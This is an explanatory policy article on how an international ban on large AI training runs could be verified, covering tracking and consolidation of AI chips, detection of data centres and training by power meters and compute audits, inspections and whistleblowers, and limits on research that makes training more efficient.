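Most chips would stay where they are. According to the notes on this article in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, owners of large data centres could keep their buildings and chips if they accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues would convert existing sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and move all clusters with fewer than 1,000. They suggest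 that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public use, which requires it to pay compensation.

The sites must also be within reach of inspectors. The treaty suggests a journey of no more than 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The agency can tell a country to use fewer sites if there are too many to monitor.

A government must give the agency 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, within the country or across a border. The draft treaty lets the agency watch the move, while the MIRI report requires the agency's approval. Emergency moves don't have to wait. A broken chip counts as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could declare broken chips scrap, repair them and use them at an undeclared site.

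### Following new chips from the factory

Inspectors would track each new AI chip from manufacture to installation at a declared site, starting at the factories that make its two main parts: the logic chip, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies it with data quickly. They would then follow the parts through testing, packaging (joining them into one unit) and assembly into servers. If the agency could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until the agency could.

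Yudkowsky and Soares think AI chips can be found and monitored because so few companies can make them. Their notes on production for the book put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%. Most AI chips come from one family of TSMC manufacturing processes, which probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips also need. TSMC depends on machines from ASML that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain.

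Some factories that make AI chips also make phone chips, which the ban would not restrict. Inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

The agency would normally approve sales of chips between member countries, but it would judge sales of chip-making machines case by case, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Those factories could make new chips for much longer than the few years that a chip stays useful. Scher and colleagues would also let their council cap the number of AI chips made each year, at a level that allows for replacements and modest growth but not for a stockpile that would shorten a country's breakout time. If tracking proved impossible, the fallback in both texts is to ban the production of new AI chips. Fewer chips could then go missing, but people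 would lose the permitted uses of the chips that were never made, and inspectors would still have to visit the factories.

The draft treaty is unclear about small buyers. Its production article would require tracking every new chip until it reaches a declared site, but its consolidation article lets people keep small numbers of chips elsewhere. Governments would only have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and the drafters decided against a formal register of all such sales. A final treaty would need to specify where tracking ends for a chip that goes to a university laboratory.

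### What gives a large data centre away

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. At 0.7 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100 chips draw 70 megawatts. A whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, so the site would need about 140 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the substations and heavy transmission lines needed to supply that much power, and the building's heat shows up in thermal images. An inspector who got inside would immediately recognise the server racks and cooling equipment.

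A state could bury the power lines, but this is slow and expensive, and satellites could detect the digging. It could also generate power on site. Yudkowsky and Soares think the diesel generators at Cheyenne Mountain, an underground American military complex in Colorado, could probably power about 10,000 advanced AI chips, and that this would take about one tank truck of fuel a day.

The supplement's estimate of 20 truckloads of diesel a day for 200,000 chips is about right for the chips alone. Ten thousand chips at 0.7 kilowatts each draw 7 megawatts, or 168,000 kilowatt-hours a day. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a good generator turns roughly 40% of it into electricity, so the chips would need about 42,000 litres a day, around the capacity of a large tank truck. Cooling and other equipment would roughly double this, to two trucks a day for 10,000 chips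 and about 40 for 200,000.

Fuel deliveries could reveal a long training run far above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but probably not a short one just over it. At full speed, 10,000 H100s reach the limit in 28 hours, and the whole site would use about 100,000 litres of fuel, which the operators could store in advance. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 117 days and nearly 10 million litres, or more than 200 truckloads.

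Yudkowsky and Soares say that states could find every relevant data centre as long as a cutting-edge AI takes more than 100,000 chips to train. But to enforce the treaty's own limit, governments also need to find much smaller sites. The drafters think intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A site with 1,000 H100s needs about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large factory or hospital might use, so its power use would not reveal it.

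### Chips sold before the ban

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should search for existing chips as well as track new ones, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Tracking only new chips would be much simpler, and factories are now making chips so fast that the existing ones will soon be a small part of the total. Scher and colleagues also reject a voluntary register, because some owners would refuse to sign up and because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

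The book's answer is strongest for the first years of a ban. If AI chips last only a few years, most untracked ones would eventually wear out or become obsolete, and a system that tracked only new chips would then cover nearly all working chips. Until then, though, the untracked chips could run a great deal of forbidden training, and lightly used chips may last longer.

In an appendix to the MIRI report, Scher and colleagues set out a search that starts with the largest clusters:

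| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Under monitoring by | Most useful tools inside the country |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, satellite images, inspections |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with people who build and maintain data centres |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, undercover operations |
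| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, payments for chips, undercover operations, monitoring of the black market |

On the first day, national and international staff would go to the major data centres to stop anyone taking chips out, while aircraft watched from above. By the tenth day, inspectors would be investigating every site with unexplained high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of electricity to data centres. Foreign inspectors would later travel with the smaller clusters as their owners moved them. The timetable assumes that governments have prepared, and are already monitoring clusters of more than 1,000 chips when the agreement takes effect.

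Both texts require every covered cluster to be at a declared site within 120 days, but Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest ones to take two years. An owner of 99 H100s who ignored the deadline would be breaking the law but might go undetected for those two years. At full speed, the chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, more than the estimate for DeepSeek's R1. The supplement's notes suggest that the treaty could set later deadlines for smaller clusters. This would match what inspectors can do but give states more time to hide chips.

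Sales records are the main check on what owners report. Investigators would ask chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and server companies such as Dell and Supermicro, who bought their products over the previous few years, and compare the answers with what owners declared. Governments could buy chips from small owners or offer those owners cheap electricity at a monitored site. They could also update the chips' built-in software to report their location, but an owner can decline an update, and a capable state could probably defeat it. American legislators have considered similar measures for exported chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certificates from American companies, and location checks that use signals to and from a trusted server. The time a signal takes to return limits how far the chip can be from the server.

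Chips with secure built-in tracking might not need to be kept at a few declared sites. The supplement's notes cite an estimate that developers would need two to five years to make such tracking resistant to states that cheat covertly. The drafters knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

These methods work best when a government is honestly looking for chips that companies and individuals own. Showing that the government itself isn't hiding any is much harder, because it could falsify its register and sales records. Scher and colleagues would let foreign inspectors check samples of sales data, and they also rely on satellites, whistleblowers and intelligence on smuggling. They argue that even a secret state project would probably have bought its chips from a traceable seller.

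The draft treaty also lets the agency carry out challenge inspections at suspected sites if a majority of its council agrees. The country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. That would make it hard to remove 10,000 chips from a data centre before inspectors arrive. But the agency has to know where to look, and it can carry out at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country unless the council changes the number. That is few for a country with many suspicious small sites.

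### How many chips exist and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts their electricity demand at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, around a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

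The stock has grown since. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the number of AI chips in data centres is on course to rise from about 20 million to about 200 million by the end of 2028, and that hundreds of major data centres are under construction.

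The growing number of AI chips makes them harder to track, but their ownership has also become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to register most of the world's AI chips could start with the records of these five American companies.

The largest sites are also far bigger than the minimum size satellites can detect. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, put xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts of total site power per chip, that would supply about 675,000 H100s. Those chips could pass the treaty's limit in about 25 minutes, so inspectors would need to be there from the first day.

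The supplement says Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, which is now an overstatement. Google, for example, largely uses its own chips, called TPUs, which together have the computing power of almost 4 million H100s. Investigators would need records from more designers than the supplement suggests, including companies that keep most of their chips for their own use. The factories that make the chips matter more to a ban than the designers do, and there are still very few outside China.

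### Smuggled chips and China's own production

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. Other estimates are near the lower end of that range. Epoch AI's April article cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist, made with significant uncertainty, that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 H100s and older A100s in 2024. It also cites reports of at least tens of thousands more chips in 2025.

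Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the American companies. That comparison is useful for judging who leads the AI race, but breaking a ban would take far fewer chips. Even the lowest estimate of smuggled chips would be more than enough to pass the limit if someone gathered them in one place. Not counting smuggled chips, Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. If the highest smuggling estimate were right, the official figures would miss about as many chips as they include.

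Chinese authorities could find many of these smuggled chips if they wanted to, since the chips are presumably running in Chinese data centres. Owners would be more willing to declare them if they did not expect punishment. American officials could check less on their own, because the smugglers' customers do not appear in Nvidia's sales records.

China's own chips raise a similar difficulty. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, after tighter American controls interrupted Nvidia's exports. Huawei's output is still small. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a sponsored chart and so only a rough guide, lists 132,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the chart's total, against 2.96 million for Nvidia.

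But even this rate would fill a data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents in about ten weeks. The supplement calls the supply chain "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". Scher and colleagues repeat the point but add that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Inspectors at TSMC and ASML would learn little about it, so the agency would need Beijing's permission to inspect Chinese factories. Huawei's factories would then be a few more sites to watch, but if Beijing refused, the agency would have to rely on satellites and spies to estimate China's output.

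### How much governments could account for

With American cooperation, governments could account with confidence for the 71% that the five large companies own, probably within weeks. The companies know what they bought, their suppliers have matching records, and their main sites are too big to hide. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share overlaps with the five companies' share but is not the same, since American companies also build abroad.

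Another 24% or so belongs to non-Chinese owners outside the five. Some, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, run large sites that would be almost as easy to register. Others are smaller, and the public data do not show how the chips are split between the two groups. Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's stock, although intelligence agencies presumably know more.

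The Chinese companies' 5% is also uncertain, because satellites could find the biggest sites but other governments would depend on Beijing for a complete count. The smuggled chips, between 0.5% and 5% of a stock of 20 million, are the largest known group that might never be registered at all. Nobody has a good count of the small clusters owned by universities, start-ups and individuals.

Even if governments registered 99% of 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 200,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days if someone could gather and connect them. The same chips would be much less dangerous scattered in small groups, because training across slow connections is harder. Inspectors should therefore focus on preventing unregistered chips from being brought together, and should worry more about a hidden site with 10,000 chips than about 10,000 chips spread over a thousand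 offices.

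## Checking what the monitored chips are used for

Once AI chips are in declared sites, inspectors still have to find out what the chips are used for. The ban lets people keep using existing models but forbids large training runs, and the same H100 can be used for either. An inspector who counts 10,000 H100s at a site knows that it could pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, but not whether it has.

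Article VII of the draft treaty, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets the agency check all chip use at declared sites, continuously and in person. The agency may use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters, mechanisms built into chips, operators' declarations and re-runs of the declared work. It may also restrict how the chips operate. Scher and colleagues include almost the same article in the MIRI report, and expect that inspectors would need to combine several of these methods.

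The article mainly covers training. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing model isn't helping with forbidden research. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Stronger models have appeared since, so a ban that started now would probably need checks on inference too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning every prompt and answer with software that recognises restricted research. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so the scan would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

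### Inspectors, cameras and meters

Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers and question staff, and cameras can show whether anyone removes chips or changes the cabling between them. Governments already station inspectors in private businesses. American meat plants, for example, may not slaughter animals unless an inspector is present. But a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering questions, so the agency also needs measurements.

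The chips in a large training run compute together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in step. Inference has no such regular cycle, because users send requests at irregular times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's main supply could detect the training cycle. In simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using only two meter readings a second. They had no recordings from a real data centre, and any other job with a similar cycle would also set off their method.

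In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200, recorded the chip doing permitted work, and programmed a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training. Over a day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training that he had inserted among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and it gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In two earlier trials that year, other researchers used labelled examples to build software that distinguished training from other work with 97% and 98% accuracy. Detection rates fell sharply, in one case to 43%, against some attempts at disguise that were not in those examples.

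Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. False alarms would also be a problem at a large site. If each of 100,000 chips had its own probe, and each probe gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would need a way to combine the readings before investigating.

The monitor also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of the recording, the alarm went off almost constantly, which inspectors would notice. When forbidden work contaminated the recording, the monitor could miss training with no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to know exactly what the chip was running while they recorded it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested that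 an inspector review the operator's code during the recording and afterwards monitor only the chip's power use. They thought many outside measurements would be easy to fool without this review, so even a simple meter may require a brief look at secret code.

### Limiting the links between chips

The agency can also make large training runs impractical. Most large runs need very fast connections between chips, because each chip works on part of the data and then shares its proposed adjustments to the weights with the others. A chatbot's answers can be sent over much slower connections because they are only text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The groups could still answer users' questions, but could not efficiently train one model together.

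Inspectors could install the slow links with existing networking equipment and check them with cameras and visits, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart thought this might be one of the most effective methods if governments needed an agreement soon. The draft treaty allows it, along with limits on chip speed, memory speed and number format.

However, a group of 128 chips is too large for the draft treaty's limits. At full speed, 128 H100s on their own would pass the 10²³ FLOP limit for post-training in about nine days and the main limit in about three months. The agency would have to make the groups much smaller or combine the slow links with another method. The links might also be too slow for permitted services that handle images or video. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this safeguard, and the draft treaty would restrict research on such methods.

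### Mechanisms built into chips

A chip could keep a protected log of its own work, or be built to run only with a licence. Under one scheme, a regulator would license each chip for a set period or amount of computing, and renew the licence only if the chip's records matched what the operator had declared. Scher and colleagues would also let the council in their proposed agreement disable chips remotely if it could not confirm that a country was complying.

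Inspectors could learn more from such mechanisms than from any other method. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns of unsolved technical problems and severe security risks, such as relying on a supplier that one side doesn't trust. Chips that are not secure enough might also need replacing.

Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative for chips already in use. Engineers would put a separate secure processor beside each chip or server and seal both in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with the box. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, while secure features inside the chips might take three to five.

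### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Under compute accounting, the operator logs every job its chips run and any time they stand idle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the log must account for the site's full capacity, and that none of the jobs may be part of a forbidden run. An operator who hid a training run would therefore have to invent other jobs to fill the gap. To catch invented jobs, the agency would rerun randomly chosen entries on machines that both sides trust and compare the results.

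Checking a small sample of the log is enough to detect false entries if they make up a noticeable share of it. If a share f of the entries is false and the agency checks n of them, its chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If the operator of a site with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers logs each server's work hourly, a 30-day month produces 900,000 entries. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up the whole site for 28 of the month's 720 hours, so hiding it would make about 3.9% of the entries false.

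| Entries checked | Chance of catching a false one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 50 | 86% |
| 100 | 98% |

A single server could repeat a hundred entries in about four days. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in 2.8 hours, so only 0.39% of its entries would be false, and the agency would need to check about 1,000 to have the same 98% chance. The operator would gain little by spreading the run over several months, because the agency would draw a new sample every month.

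The calculation assumes that a false entry always fails when the agency repeats the computation. Baker and colleagues list this assumption among the open problems, because an operator might write code or data designed to pass the check. An honest operator might also fail, since running the same model twice can give slightly different results.

The agency must also measure a site's total computing accurately, which is difficult because the draft treaty's limit is so low. If the agency could estimate the total only to within 5%, the uncertainty over a month at 10,000 H100s would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues mainly consider much larger violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s at full speed for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on samples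 and estimates may not be able to tell small violations from statistical noise.

### Switching the chips off

If the agency isn't satisfied that it can tell what some chips are doing, the draft treaty requires their owner to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. Scher and colleagues expect this rule to be needed at first. They think chip owners could get round current remote monitoring, so until it improves, a site could have working chips only if inspectors were there permanently.

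Checking that a chip is off is much easier than identifying what it is computing, because a chip without power cannot compute. The draft treaty asks countries to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, so a site's electricity use should show whether its AI chips are running. But shutting chips off would end the services they provided, and their owner could later switch them on again. Owners who refuse every check lose the use of their chips, which gives them a reason to cooperate with inspectors.

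### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they had examined would need years of research first. They were still hopeful, because physical access to data centres could often replace technology that did not exist. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated the readiness of a long list of measures. These are the ones that bear most directly on chip use:

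| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres | High |
| Controls at the data centre, such as limits on links and outside measurements | High |
| Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Medium |
| Mechanisms built into chips | Low |
| Monitoring software | Low |

A high rating meant that no technological obstacle remained, and a low rating meant that nobody had even a working prototype. The high rating is reasonable for inspections but generous for outside measurements. Scher himself had written a year earlier that many such measurements could probably be fooled, and the 2026 trials with meters covered only single chips and simulated sites.

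Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six largely independent layers of checks: secure features in chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified. But they expect states could probably get round the first three layers, which are technical, until research makes substantial progress. They think the other three, which depend on people, could start with relatively little preparation.

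Experts disagree most about hardware mechanisms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board consulted Baker and Scher, among others, so its brief is not fully independent of the other assessments.

If a ban began soon, governments would have to rely mainly on inspectors, slow links and switching chips off. Inspectors could use current meters to decide where to look, but not to prove that a site was complying.

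### Objections to the checks

Reinforcement learning makes training look more like inference, because for much of the run the model is only producing attempts at a task. The draft treaty doesn't specify whether the computing used for these attempts counts towards the limits. Kimpson's good result doesn't show whether meters could detect reinforcement learning, because his training runs fine-tuned models on existing data.

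One possible answer is to check whether the weights change. A permitted chatbot can run on the same weights for months, but reinforcement learning has to change them. A trusted device could compare short digital fingerprints of the weights from different days without revealing the weights themselves. The agency could also insist on seeing what the attempts were for. If neither check worked, it could switch the chips off.

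The checks could also expose secrets. To repeat a job, the agency needs the operator's code and often its weights. Scher and Thiergart think that in a world where governments needed such an agreement, this material might be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. An army or intelligence agency might also own more than 16 H100-equivalents for work unrelated to AI.

Researchers have proposed ways to check chip use while revealing less. The machines that repeat a job could report only whether the declaration was true, and rival governments could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also mentions confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run agreed code without seeing each other's data, but doubts it would withstand attacks by every state. At sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would use more automated checks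 and admit fewer foreign inspectors, though they acknowledge that other countries might find this unfair.

The agency can let a government switch off its chips instead of revealing what they are used for. Inspectors would still need enough access to confirm that the chips were off, so this option protects code and weights but can't satisfy an army that won't let any foreigner in.

Many of the chips already sold lack strong security features, and the UN board expects that putting advanced mechanisms into enough of the world's chips will take a few years. This matters less if the agency relies on outside devices, which engineers can add to existing chips. Owners could switch off any old chips that the agency still could not check.

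Distrust of the equipment is harder to overcome. The American and Chinese governments might each suspect that the other's monitoring devices were also collecting secrets, or that the other had altered its own chips to produce false logs. Baker and colleagues suggest using devices that both sides have examined, but they count detecting hidden hardware flaws among the difficult unsolved problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) looks for a way to show that a cluster ran no undeclared work without relying on a processor that both sides trust. It does not settle whether the declared work was allowed.

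A meter outside the chip avoids part of this problem, because the inspector can own it and the operator need not touch it. The problem nearly disappears when the chips are off, since each government can bring its own meter and confirm that no power is reaching them. Switching chips off could therefore answer most of the technical objections to checks at declared sites. It would not help with undeclared sites, because the agency can't order chips switched off if it doesn't know they are there.

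### Intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

To find undeclared sites, Article X of the draft treaty relies on other governments, people with inside knowledge, and inspections at short notice. Parties promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance, and not to hide their activities from them. A division of the agency collects the information that governments choose to share. Neither text requires anyone to spy, because Scher and colleagues think that governments that fear superintelligence will spy for their own safety. In the MIRI report, the United States and China would each run their own checks, and the technical body would have to give both countries all its information.

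Whistleblowers could report hidden chips, forbidden training or false declarations. The draft treaty protects employees, officials, suppliers and researchers, and their families, from dismissal, prosecution and violence. It cancels any confidentiality contract that would prevent a report, and requires other parties to offer asylum. Asylum is probably the most useful protection, since a government that was secretly breaking the ban would be unlikely to respect the others.

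Scher and colleagues think people inside a secret project might come forward because they fear superintelligence. They also consider paying whistleblowers, but worry that this would look like paying people to betray their countries. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well whistleblowing would work, because it depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. A project with thousands of chips needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk, but running an existing model on a few chips might involve only a handful of people.

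A report from a whistleblower or an intelligence service could lead to a challenge inspection. In both texts, the inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors, so the agency keeps lists of acceptable people in advance. The inspectors may pass on only information that bears on the agreement. These rules protect the inspected country's secrets, but the approval rule gives a guilty government a chance to dispute the choice of inspectors while the 24-hour deadline runs.

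The texts differ over who can order an inspection. Under the draft treaty, a majority of the fifteen council members could send inspectors to the United States or China against that country's wishes. Scher and colleagues require consensus, so on a council of two, either government could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness because the two countries that could most easily break the ban would be the hardest to inspect. The two countries' intelligence services would reduce the problem but could not look inside a closed building. The two governments could reduce it further by agreeing in advance to treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements already allow this.

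## Stopping research that makes AI training more efficient

Even if inspectors accounted for every chip, the ban could fail if researchers kept finding ways to train strong models with less computing. Both the draft treaty and the MIRI report would therefore restrict research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is necessary here because AI improves through both more computing and better algorithms, and limiting only one would let progress continue through the other.

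### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Suppose better methods divide the computing needed for a given level of ability by r every year. After t years, a training run can match one that used rᵗ times as much computing at the start. The draft treaty's ban threshold (10²⁴ FLOP) is 100 times its reporting threshold (10²² FLOP). Once rᵗ reaches 100, which takes ln 100 ÷ ln r years, a run too small to require reporting can match the smallest run that would be banned today.

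Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how quickly training becomes more efficient. They found that the computing needed to reach a set score halved about every eight months, which means it fell to roughly a third each year. At that rate, in about 4.2 years, sixteen H100s could get in a week the result that now takes them two years and 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate covers only pre-training, and the 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months.

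A later estimate from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind is higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of 38 tests on one scale of ability and estimates that training efficiency improves about 6-fold a year. The estimate depends on how much ability rises when a developer adds only computing power. That figure comes from just twelve models, in three families of Meta's Llama series, which separately imply rates of 4-, 5- and 20-fold a year. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The paper also warns that the rate may differ between small and large training runs.

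*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which a MIRI researcher posted in December 2025, gives the highest of these figures. He looked for the smallest training run that had reached each level of a common ability index between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average of the trends gave about 60 times a year, and the median gave 16. His overall estimate was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A critic replied that the method was unreliable because the rates for different levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. Using the same data, the critic still forecast that the compute needed would fall roughly thirteenfold over the following year.

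The 2025 post measures how soon a small developer can copy what a large one has already done, which is closer to the risk a ban has to address. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because the follower can train on text from a stronger model. The ban would leave strong models in service, so a secret developer could keep training on their output.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author, who worked on some of those estimates, guesses 10×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites three separate sources that put the rate near 3× or 4×.

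| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until the gap closes | Years at the ends of the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 4.2 | 2.8 to 7.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2.6 | 1.2 to never |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10 times | 2.0 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| MIRI researcher, overall view | 20 times | 1.5 | 0.9 to 6.6 |
| MIRI researcher, highest result | 60 times | 1.1 | none given |

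This arithmetic assumes that better methods help small runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but the paper could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. Much of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed about 8 times less computing than the older LSTM design to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

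If most gains grow with scale in this way, a ceiling on the size of runs would itself slow progress, and small secret runs would benefit least, which would weaken the case for restricting research. However, the experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a run of 10²² FLOP would be ten thousand times larger than the largest of them. Epoch AI's author calculates that the results, extended to 10²³ FLOP, still imply gains of about 2.2 times a year, which would close the treaty's gap in 5.7 years.

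On the central estimates, a fixed limit on computing would last about six years at most, but Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that could last for decades. For the limit to last 20 years, the computing needed for training could halve no more than once every three years. It halves every eight months on the 2024 estimate, and every two months if efficiency improves 60-fold a year. A research ban could therefore work without stopping progress completely, but only by slowing it a great deal.

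### Why lowering the limits is not enough

Governments could leave research alone and keep lowering the limits. If training efficiency tripled every year, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about a third of one within three and a half years, roughly the power of one strong desktop graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

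Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. Governments would have time to adjust the limits if progress were steady, but might have none after a jump. Methods outside the present approach to AI might need far less computing from the start. Scher and colleagues argue that much better methods probably exist, because people learn from far less data than current models do.

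### The five restricted classes

The draft treaty in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies defines restricted research as work in any of these classes:

1. Better methods for creating frontier models, if they would make models more capable or AI more efficient.
2. Training spread across many sites, and training methods suited to consumer hardware.
3. Approaches to AI other than machine learning.
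4. Better ways to manufacture AI chips or their components.
5. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The first class is very broad, since the treaty counts model designs, training algorithms, and the selection and generation of training data as methods. Banning the two classes of chip research partly serves to protect the inspections. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. More efficient chips also use less electricity, so a data centre full of them would be easier to hide, and a new way of making chips might bypass the few factories that inspectors watch.

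Scher and colleagues restrict a narrower range of research in the MIRI report. They list four classes, omitting the one on other approaches to AI, although overseers may add such approaches if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. They restrict only work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and they expressly permit research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

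In both texts, a research division of the overseeing body sorts restricted research into two groups, controlled and banned. Governments must monitor controlled research and open it to review, and they must prevent banned research. They may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, or supply tools or chips for it. The list is long because a company in one country could hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Neither text specifies which kinds of projects belong in each group, so the division would decide how strict the ban is in practice.

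### Watching the researchers

Each government would have a national agency keep in touch with scientists in neighbouring fields and tell them which research is restricted. The agency would also set penalties severe enough to deter restricted work, and run a secure channel through which people who make a forbidden discovery by accident could report it without spreading it.

International staff would check on the national agencies by interviewing people who once did restricted research or now work in related areas, and by placing auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. They would also track where the researchers work. The draft treaty adds tracking of their whereabouts, while the MIRI report mentions only their employment, and lets a researcher's own government sit in on interviews that American and Chinese officials conduct.

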